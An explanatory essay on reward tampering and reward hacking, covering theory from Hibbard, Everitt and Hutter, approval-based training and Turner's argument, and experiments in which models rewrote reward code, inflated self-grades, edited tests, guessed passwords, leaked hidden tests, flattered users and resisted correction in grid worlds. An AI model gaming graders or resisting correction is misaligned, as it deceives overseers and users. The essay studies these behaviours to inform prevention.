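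u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

If the office robot assigns a 90 per cent probability to a clean floor, which scores 0, and a 10 per cent probability to four messes, which score −4, its utility for that step is −0.4.

The history includes the robot's own actions, so a robot that has seen four messes, covers its lens and then receives a spotless image can infer that the messes are still there. With an accurate model, it therefore maximises the intended reward and chooses cleaning, which earns −5.61, over covering the lens, which earns −40.

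### A world with one hidden variable

Hibbard's first example is a world of three true-or-false variables, which I will rename A, B and C for clarity.

At each step, B takes the value that A had at the previous step, and C takes the value that B had. A becomes true if exactly one of B and C was true, and false otherwise, but with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. The agent sees A and C but never B. It also has a switch that lets it replace both observations with any values it chooses. At each step the agent names "true" or "false", and scores 1 if this matches B and 0 if it doesn't.

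The designers can't write "match B" into the agent at the start, because it hasn't learned a model yet. Instead, they describe the variable as the one in the environment that the agent doesn't observe. The agent then spends a training period trying out its actions. With the switch off, its observations mostly repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so the agent needs a third variable to explain the cycle. If it turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached had the switch stayed off. The model therefore has to include something that keeps changing while the agent isn't observing it.

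Once it has learned the rules, the agent knows that B is always the A it saw one step earlier, so while it watches it can match B every time. With the switch on, it has to work out A from older observations, and any unseen reversal also spoils later predictions. The rules give these chances of success for an agent that makes the best possible guess:

| Consecutive steps with the switch on | Chance of matching B at the next step |
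|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 0.72 |
| 700 | 0.50 |

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives slightly different figures, 0.99 for watching and 0.5 for permanent delusion, but using the switch still lowers the expected score, even for a single step. The switch lets the agent choose what it observes, but observations earn no points.

In Hibbard's other example, the agent can see the variable that matters but has to predict it one step ahead. The variable takes a new random value every fourth step. An agent that observes the variable predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875, while a deluded agent averages 0.5.

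Hibbard acknowledges that these are two examples, not a general proof. The method also fails if the designers' description matches nothing in the learned model, or matches several things. "The unobserved variable" picks out B because the world is so small. Hibbard's more realistic suggestion, a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, requires the agent's model to contain parts recognisable as John Smith and as his health.

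The agent has a motive to keep watching only because it is uncertain. If A never reversed, an agent that knew the rules could predict B forever without looking, so it would neither gain nor lose from the switch. Hibbard replies that the real universe is never perfectly predictable. Still, a robot that has cleaned a locked, empty office would lose very little by falsifying its camera image.

The description must also pick out the right part of the world, because a reward sensor is a physical object and its reading is part of the world's state. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent whose utility function is defined on that reading would have a direct incentive to delude itself. The incentive disappears only if utility doesn't depend on the condition of the sensor.

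### Judging the future by the present reward function

Agents that can rewrite their reward function need a different safeguard. Everitt and colleagues call it current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can change any part of their own code. If Θₜ denotes the settings of the reward function at step t, an ordinary agent adds up the rewards R(Sₜ; Θₜ), scoring each future state by the function in force at the time. An agent using Schmidhuber's method at step k instead adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), scoring every future state by the function it has now, so it gains nothing directly by rewriting the function later.

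But rewriting the reward function would still change how the agent behaves later, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents by whether they plan for this. A TI-considering agent (TI for time-inconsistency) does, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would go on choosing by its present reward function, whatever happens to that function.

In the grid world with one diamond and two rocks, the function starts with the mistaken values of +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. Leaving aside the cost of extra steps, the two agents forecast these totals:

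| Plan | What the agent would then deliver | TI-considering forecast | TI-ignoring forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, who corrects the values | The diamond | −1 | 2 |
| Avoid the user | Both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Set both values to +1 | Everything | 1 | 2 |

The TI-considering agent delivers the rocks, and it resists correction for the same reason that it does not change its values. The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to walk around the user or to visit the tiles that change the values, so it meets the user, receives the correction and delivers the diamond. It is open to correction only because it plans on the false expectation that it will go on collecting rocks.

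Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could inspect the function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. Both results also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the function itself. The result for TI-considering agents further assumes that changes to the function carry no information about the world. Otherwise such an agent might change its function just to learn from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let people change it.

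They also describe agents that plan for corrections without resisting them. A direct-learning agent treats what users tell it as evidence about the intended reward, so in the grid world it goes to the user as soon as possible. It might also interrogate users by force, and it may dismiss a genuine correction if its designers have misdescribed how feedback relates to what people want. A counterfactual agent pursues the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Its actual actions can't change what would have happened under that policy, but it may ignore a correction that people make only because of what it actually did.

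*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging by present values into a practical training method. When the agent receives a reward it didn't predict, it trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies' behaviour by its present estimates, and keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it does at least as well. In the paper's version of the grid world, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to +10. The agent still estimates that rocks are bad, so the copy that has learned to fetch them scores lower and the agent discards the experience.

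In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents using this method earned about as much intended reward as agents trained on it directly, while ordinary learners exploited the flaws. If the agent's evaluation of a policy is never wrong by more than 1 point, each experience it accepts can lower the forecast policy's intended reward by at most 2 points. The agent needs some initial experience in which no hacking occurs, and without any it behaved like an ordinary learner. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward estimates learned from that initial experience also worked, so much of the protection seems to come from early data free of hacking.

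### Remedies for falsified inputs

Keeping the present reward function doesn't help when the agent falsifies the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies for this.

One design rewards the agent based on its whole history of actions and observations. In the grid world with fake diamonds, the reward function could give reward only if the agent steps up once, steps right once and then stops, which gets it the real diamond. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But designers who already knew that policy could program it directly. They want a function that also rewards success by routes they haven't thought of, which is much harder to write.

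The other remedy develops Hibbard's idea. The reward function receives the agent's belief state, the summary of past experience that the agent uses to predict its next observation. In the grid world, trying to add a fifth fake diamond removes all the fakes and clears the agent's view. To predict what it will see after that, the agent must track where the real diamonds are, and a reward function can use that information.

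This works only if the function interprets the belief state correctly. Otherwise, the agent may seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. A belief state also can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so if no observation ever distinguishes real diamonds from fakes, the agent's beliefs won't either. Designers can reduce this problem by giving reward only when it is clear that the task is complete, which gives the agent a reason to make its completion clear.

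### Reward as evidence

Model-based utility functions require designers to write down what they want, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning people can reward whatever they like. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this convenience in value reinforcement learning, where the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function.

This isn't enough by itself, because the agent can manufacture the evidence. Suppose a chess-playing agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that its trainers value a loss at −1 and a 1/3 chance that they value it at +1, with a neutral result worth 0 in both cases. If the agent loses and sets its reward sensor to always read +1, it will conclude that its trainers wanted it to lose, since only that hypothesis predicts a reward of +1 for losing. It values this outcome at 1, so it loses on purpose. Everitt and Hutter prove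 that an agent of this kind behaves exactly like an ordinary reward-maximiser.

The agent may therefore take an action only if, for every state that might result, its prediction of the reward its sensor will show agrees with the prediction implied by its beliefs about the utility function. This rule forbids losing with the sensor rigged to show +1, because the agent would be certain to see +1 but the chance that a loss really deserves +1 is only 1/3. Losing with an unaltered sensor is permitted, but its expected value is (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral result.

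Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely I think it is that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Looking while holding a picture of milk in front of my eyes breaks this rule, because I would know in advance what I would see.

The designers don't have to list the possible ways of tampering, or find out from the agent's internal states whether its sensor is intact. But the rule doesn't catch every broken sensor. A sensor stuck at 0 would pass after a neutral result. The two predictions must also agree whenever the sensor is intact, and Everitt and Hutter's most practical way to ensure this relies on a few situations in which the designers are sure that the agent isn't deluded. In a simulation with 20 states, two such situations were enough. An ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward.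 Under most settings, the rule limited the other agent to states with an intact sensor.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Hibbard warns that an agent maximising utility under a constraint has reason to remove the constraint. An agent with a single action cannot benefit from removing it, but one that acts repeatedly might.

### Asking about one action and taking another

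In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed a method in which a supervisor rates how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, and the agent tries only to get a high rating for its next action. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. The method needs neither a model of the world nor a utility function over the world's states.

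Suppose cleaning deserves a rating of 1 and pressing a certain button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. An agent that always asks for a rating of the action it takes gets 1 for cleaning and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now suppose the agent chooses which action to ask about independently of which one it takes, and presses the button half the time. Half of the ratings for each action then include the extra 10 points, so the averages are 6 for cleaning and 5 for pressing. The true difference of 1 remains, and the agent learns to clean.

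This requires that tampering raise all ratings equally. If pressing the button adds 10 only to ratings of pressing, the averages are 1 for cleaning and 5 for pressing, so the agent learns to press. If it pressed the button less than a tenth of the time, it would still learn to clean. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can often tolerate such "self-aggrandizing actions" if they are rare enough, but leave this for later work.

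The experiments tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so an agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks. The experiments combined approval with two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
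| Ordinary, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block in small steps that often went undetected. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from approval and short-sightedness, and decoupling reduced tampering further. But the approval was unusually good because it came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. Human supervisors may be much less accurate.

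*MONA* keeps the approval and the short-sightedness but drops the decoupling. In its grid world, blocking the camera leads to reward only later, when the agent pushes in a second box. An agent trained on immediate approval gets no credit for that later reward, so it has no incentive to block the camera unless the overseer approves of doing so. According to the accompanying theorem, the agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by misleading the person who gives it. Hacking over several steps can also return if the approval depends on observed outcomes.

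This protection may keep an agent from finding good actions that experts fail to recognise. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent that learned only from experts' approval might never have found it. Both forms of approval training rely on a supervisor's forecast of what an action will lead to and do not check the state of the world.

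### Delusion in the model instead of the senses

Hibbard's agent scores a model that it has built from its own actions and observations, so it doesn't score the world itself either. If one robot works in a real office and another has the same history in a perfect simulation, their utilities are equal, just as under hedonism the deceived businessman has the same welfare as his undeceived counterpart. Critics can object that "real" now means only "real according to the model", and that an agent that can't gain by falsifying its observations may gain by falsifying its model.

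The first part of this objection is correct. Nobody can base a choice on facts they have no evidence of, so no design can guarantee that an agent's score is right about the world. But the agent doesn't need that guarantee to refuse a delusion it can foresee. Suppose the robot could edit its model so that it believed the floor was clean. After the edit, it would give every step a score of 0. But it decides whether to make the edit using its present model, which predicts that the four messes will remain. It therefore scores the edit at −40 and cleaning at −5.61.

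A person who refuses to enter Nozick's machine can reason in the same way. She knows that inside it she would believe she was writing a great novel, but she can see now that there would be no novel. Everitt and Hutter write that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine and an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not.

The reply depends on which model the robot uses for scoring. If the designers had it score each future step with the model it would have at that step, the edit would be worth 0 and the robot would make it. Even with the right model, the robot avoids only the illusions it can recognise in advance. This is weaker than Moore's condition, because Moore thinks an illusion makes the universe worse whether or not anybody can detect it.

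The agent may fail to recognise them because its model is already wrong. Hibbard imagines an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. Maximisation makes such errors more dangerous, because an agent that searches for the highest predicted score will tend to find plans that its model overrates. When Opryshko and colleagues removed their screening step and froze the reward estimates, one simulated walking robot's predicted return rose far above anything it could achieve, while its actual performance collapsed.

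In another of their tests, an agent waters tomatoes, and a bucket makes every tomato look watered. Their method stopped the agent from exploiting the bucket only when they gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes. Judging the future by the present model doesn't prevent this exploitation if that model already scores the illusion as success.

A change in the agent's concepts causes a different problem. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is 90 per cent sure which of two states the world is in. Its present model might represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that treats the first number as the probability of success would then encourage the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the world had changed. A TI-considering agent may try to prevent this by preserving its present model, which means refusing to learn.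 A TI-ignoring agent wouldn't resist the change, but someone would have to make sure that the reward function still interpreted its beliefs correctly.

Some changes to an agent's concepts are improvements. If the office robot discovers that dark patches it took for dirt are part of the carpet's pattern, it should stop counting them. But its score would also improve if it reclassified real dirt as pattern. Freezing its concepts would prevent that error, but would also preserve its existing mistakes. Hibbard adds that an agent might try to block improvements to its utility function, because the improved function would lead it to pursue something other than what it values now.

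Finally, the present model offers no protection if training keeps rewarding appearance. The robot refuses to cover its lens only as long as it values a clean floor. If its engineers keep adjusting its estimates to match the camera-based reward, then each time it happens to cover the lens, training raises the value it assigns to doing so. Opryshko and colleagues compared an agent's behaviour before and after each update, but found that this didn't reliably prevent hacking. By the time the behaviour changed, the agent's estimates already favoured the new behaviour.

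The full method looks further ahead, but it can't correct a flaw that was in the agent's reward estimates from the start. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If an agent's reward estimates already include the boosts, the screening step will accept experiences that train the agent to collect more of them.

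## What trained systems do when they can affect their own reward

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent pursues reward because its designers defined it that way. Training, by contrast, strengthens whatever behaviour brings reward. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that this process shapes what a system does without making reward its aim.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Suppose engineers reward a robot for eating pizza. A reward optimizer would take the reward and leave the pizza if it could, whereas a robot that had come to like pizza would keep eating it after the rewards stopped. Turner expects training to produce robots that like pizza. Similarly, an office robot that has earned all its reward by cleaning would have acquired a habit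 of cleaning, and discovering that its lens has a cover would give it no reason to use the cover.

Turner later added a note restricting this argument to algorithms that reinforce actions directly, without planning. A system that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward, as Aslanides's agent did when it went straight to the tile that altered its sensors.

Language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons about what the grader probably checks, and gets more reward when it does, training will make it reason that way more often. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, add that working out what the grader rewards is useful under almost any reward function, so training has many chances to strengthen the habit.

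Turner's argument also offers no protection against tricks a system has already tried, since training reinforces those whatever the system's aims. The dispute is about opportunities the system has never met. A reward optimizer that learned of a new way to raise its reward would use it, while a system with only a habit of cleaning would not. The essay *two notions of a goal* points out that a system keeps acting but stops learning once training ends, whereas people and other agents that never stop learning do both at once. Such agents could pick up new tricks for as long as they run.

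As long as the grader rewards the intended task, a system that cares about the task and one that cares about the grade do the same things, so ordinary behaviour can't show which one a system cares about. A high score on a flawed reward can't show this either, since habit could explain it. When a model writes about "getting high reward", the phrase may only mean doing well. A useful experiment would offer reward without requiring the task, or change what the system believes the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

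### Buckets and boats

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues built small simulated worlds in which observed and intended reward differ. In one of them, an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. Each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at each step. The agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered. On one square it can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. A separate performance score, which the agent never receives, counts the plants that are actually watered. If the agent keeps the bucket on for 50 steps, it collects full reward at every step, but a watered plant has only a 22 per cent chance of staying wet throughout.

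Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, earned high reward but had low performance in this world. The bucket is a clear case of input tampering, but the result hardly counts against Turner, because an agent that starts by moving at random will soon reach the bucket by chance, and training strengthens whatever led it there. To an agent standing on that square, the bucket also looks the same as a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once, and Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that it isn't an ingenious solution of that kind.

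Another of their worlds has a badly specified reward and nothing to tamper with. A boat is meant to sail clockwise round a track, and it gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can earn as much by moving back and forth over one arrow as by completing laps.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into text versions of these worlds. The prompts described the grid and the possible actions but not the purpose or the reward. Without any training on the tomato task, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a performance of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The maximum observed reward was about 55, so GPT-5-mini was far from exploiting the bucket fully. The gap between its two scores could come from wandering into the bucket occasionally, and it had not been told that the plants needed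 water.

Their training experiments, which used smaller Qwen models on the boat race, are more informative. At 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a performance near 0, out of a possible 50 or so. Before training, they did badly on both measures, with no such gap. The models found the back-and-forth trick almost immediately, and training reinforced it before they had ever completed a lap. Turner's account explains this well, since the models only had to repeat what had already earned reward.

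Behaviour that looks good can also be misleading. Another Qwen model scored 41.27, about the maximum, in a world that tests whether agents avoid an off-switch. It scored this high because it kept walking straight onto the switch, which its written reasoning described as an item to collect.

### Models that edit or set their own reward

A 2024 experiment came closer to Turner's test. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first trained a language model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then gave it access to files that included the code for its own reward. Although the model had no training on this last task, it rewrote the reward in fewer than 1 in 500 of about 33,000 trials. A control model that had not gone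 through the earlier tasks never did so in 100,000 trials.

Training on lesser cheating therefore made reward tampering possible, but tampering remained very rare, even though the researchers had practically invited it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) also notes that the files the models edited were not used in their training. Because the edits earned no reward, the experiment measures whether a model will tamper when it first gets the chance. It does not test what happens once tampering is rewarded.

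Africa and Ting studied that later stage by letting models set their own reward from the start. Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have roughly 8 and 7 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The experiment compared three conditions, shown here with the approximate results for summarisation:

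| Condition | Model grades itself | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score | Accuracy 0.20 |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score | Self-grade exceeds accuracy by 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | Reward 0.95, accuracy 0.05, self-grade exceeds accuracy by 0.92 |

The reward and accuracy figures are for Llama. The paper's dominance lemma predicts this outcome, because manipulating is the best choice at every step if it always brings the maximum reward and honest work brings less on average.

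The "honest" condition is the important comparison, because the model still answers and then grades itself, but its grade has no effect on its reward. Inflation was 0.55 in this condition and 0.92 when the model controlled its reward, so we can attribute the difference of 0.37 to that control. If summaries in the honest condition scored about 0.20, as in the control condition, the model's grades there averaged about 0.75. In that case, giving the model control raised its grades by about 0.2 and lowered its accuracy by about 0.15, so worse summaries would account for almost half of the extra inflation.

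The 0.55 is hard to interpret because Africa and Ting graded the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference version. A good summary may use different words, so a self-grade of 0.75 alongside a ROUGE score of 0.20 isn't necessarily overconfident. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the honest condition was near zero or negative.

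Inflation in the selfgrade condition also varied by task, and was only about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and the manipulation together. This is possible because inflating a grade removes the reward for adding correctly but doesn't stop the model from doing so.

These were small models on three simple tasks, and inflating a grade takes no ingenuity. Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the models aimed at reward. High grades brought high reward, so training made them more common, and this could happen without a model representing what the grades were for.

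### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two views. They used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, about what an automatic grader rewards and what someone else prefers. They trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions of these documents. One copy might learn that the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer double ones, while the other learned the reverse. If each copy tends to write code in the style it learned the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

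The grader's and user's preferences must conflict because, in early trials that mentioned only one party's preference, models often inferred that other people shared it. A model that used single quotation marks after reading that the grader liked them might have been trying to please its users.

They applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, from the training of OpenAI's o3 model. These had gone through reinforcement learning for capability but no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing its coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

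| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify official reports showed a similar pattern. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints also sided more strongly with the grader's harmless style preferences when these conflicted with those of the user or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional European law. Their behaviour changed much less over training when the conflict was between two of those other sources. More training had therefore made them more responsive to graders in particular, not simply to whatever the documents contained.

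Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the test files. The average shift towards the grader's preference was higher than in the original models, rising from 33 percentage points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The fictional documents never mentioned test files, so the models had learned something more general than how to edit them.

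These results are difficult to explain by habits of doing the task, since such habits would give a model no reason to keep its promise only when the grader rewards honesty. But the late checkpoint isn't clearly a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. It broke its promise in order to finish the task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. Højmark and colleagues' measure also counts models that please the grader as a means to some other goal. The increase over training was measured in a single run, mostly on short programming tasks.

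Evidence about released models is patchier. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of graders in Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a test that added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut 7 per cent of the time, down from 34 per cent, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick test in one environment, and the added line may have worked partly by hinting that someone would disapprove of shortcuts.

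On balance, Turner was right that reinforcement learning doesn't by definition produce reward-maximisers, and most of the cheating in these experiments doesn't require a model to aim at reward. But some heavily trained models do act on their beliefs about what earns reward. A new opportunity to raise the reward could affect what these models do before training has ever reinforced using it.

### What frontier models do to raise their scores

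Companies train their most advanced models on large numbers of programming and computer tasks with automatic graders, and the models regularly find unintended ways to pass. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of o3-mini that learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. As training continued, it also became more deceptive about its tool use, while a comparison model that almost never cheated became less deceptive.

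Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model, with each new release. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) gives the rate of rewarded cheating, in which the model earned reward by getting answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. This happened in about 0.06 per cent of training episodes on a large family of coding tasks, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 per cent for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common. On tasks shared with other recent models, Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20 to 28 per cent of each model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. The low rate of success is therefore due in large part to how well the tasks resist cheating.

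Anthropic was less successful with tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. A small fraction of these tasks began with a login page but didn't provide a password. Models that guessed common passwords, such as "admin123", did better than models that gave up, so training encouraged guessing. In a later test on computers without this flaw in their training tasks, every Claude model tried to guess its way past the login page in every trial. Mythos 5.1 also interfered more seriously in about 20 per cent of trials. An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic withdrew them from future training until it could improve them.

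METR, a group that tests advanced AI systems, found another method in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. Its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model in that testing set-up. *Reward Hacking*, a web page summarising Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, describes two more cases. When asked to speed up a training program, the model moved the computation into a part that the grader didn't time. When asked to build a forecasting model, it found the grader's test data and trained on it.

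Using Everitt and colleagues' distinction, these cases divide as follows:

| System | What it did | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Moved work outside the timed part of a program | Bad specification |
| Mythos 5.1 | Guessed passwords to get past a login page | Bad specification |
| Mythos Preview | Trained a forecaster on the grader's test data | Input tampering |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Submitted code that revealed hidden tests | Input tampering |
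| Redwood Research's models | Edited the files that tested their code | Reward function tampering |

The timer in the speed test worked correctly, but the designers had timed the wrong thing. The login tasks rewarded completion and did not penalize breaking in. Learning the test answers is more like copying in an exam. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the speed test could also count as input tampering if its designers were entitled to assume that all the work would happen inside the timed part.

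Unlike Olds and Milner's rats, these systems cheated on particular tasks and, in most cases, still produced something that passed for a solution. Even Redwood Research's models, which interfered with the reward function, edited the tests for the problem they were working on.

Reasoning about graders is nevertheless common. At the start of its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its longer coding episodes, even when the prompt had not. The rate stayed roughly constant during training, whereas attention to graders grew across the o3 checkpoints. Anthropic thinks that in most of these episodes the model did not go on to exploit the grader.

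### When a person supplies the reward

Automatic graders can check whether a program runs, but not whether an explanation is helpful or a poem is good. For tasks like these, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some systems also use users' ratings in training.

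With this kind of training, the reward depends on what a person believes about the answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how a model can learn to get high ratings from its human evaluators or its reward model instead of doing the task. If it gets a high rating by falsely claiming that its program passed every test, it has tampered with the inputs, because the rating no longer reflects the facts the designers care about. If it praises a user's bad poem and the user rates it highly for being pleasant, the designers may have chosen the wrong reward.

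In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured how far training on approval can mislead people. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by about 18 points on programming problems.

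Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people approve 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65 per cent. If it learns to write more persuasively, so that people approve 64 per cent of its wrong answers, its approval rate rises to 77 per cent. To reach the same rate without becoming more persuasive, it would have to raise its accuracy from 50 to 74 per cent. Training will favour whichever improvement is easier to find, and it is often easier for a model to learn to sound confident than to become more accurate.

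In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The update had made the model praise users extravagantly and agree with them too readily. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Çağatan and Zhao cite this flattery as an example of reward hacking that persists despite many proposed remedies. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

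People can also reward a bias without being fooled about anything they were asked to judge. *Alignment Tampering* describes how training on human preferences can strengthen a model's tendency to promote a brand or a political cause. Nobody has to corrupt the data, and the model doesn't have to know it is in training. This could happen, for example, if a model wrote its best answers when recommending a certain brand. People who chose those answers for their quality would be rewarding the recommendations too.

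### A system told to make people happy

Raters who check answers more carefully make it harder for a system to earn approval with a wrong answer. Careful checking offers much less protection if the designers' goal is people's happiness, because a person can be right that they are happy but wrong about why.

Suppose Anna has fallen out with a friend and asks a chatbot whether the friend still likes her. Its designers reward it for its users' happiness, which they can measure perfectly. Telling her that all is well raises her happiness by 5 points. Helping her to apologise leads to awkward conversations that lower it by 3 points, but has an 80 per cent chance of restoring the friendship, which would raise it by 5. The average gain from apologising is 0.8 × 5 − 3 = 1 point, so a chatbot that maximises her happiness will reassure her.

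The observed reward correctly measures what the designers asked for, and the chatbot has not tampered with it. Hibbard's remedy wouldn't change the outcome, since an accurate model of the world would show that Anna was happy. To stop the chatbot from deceiving her, the designers would have to make her happiness count for less when the friendship it depends on isn't real. With a strict requirement that the friendship be real, the reassurance would earn 0 and helping her apologise would earn 1. If false happiness instead counted for a tenth of its value, the reassurance would earn 0.5, which is still less than helping would earn.

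Moore's penalty for false belief applies to Anna, though it may not apply to the office robot. When a chatbot deceives her, her pleasure in the friendship involves an error of judgement because she believes something false.

The chatbot also weakens Van Leeuwen's practical case against self-deception. Anna wouldn't have to keep avoiding the evidence on her own, because the chatbot could explain away each unanswered call as it happened. It could learn from millions of conversations which explanations people find comforting. As it got better at explaining the calls away, the designers could rely less on the illusion breaking down.

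A rule against false statements would not be enough. The chatbot could remind Anna of her friend's polite messages, leave out the cold ones and let her draw her own conclusion, as she might have done by herself. The reality condition has to apply to the resulting happiness, however the chatbot brings it about. But Anna will give the conversation a thumbs-up whether or not her friend likes her, so the designers can't use her approval to check whether the condition has been met.
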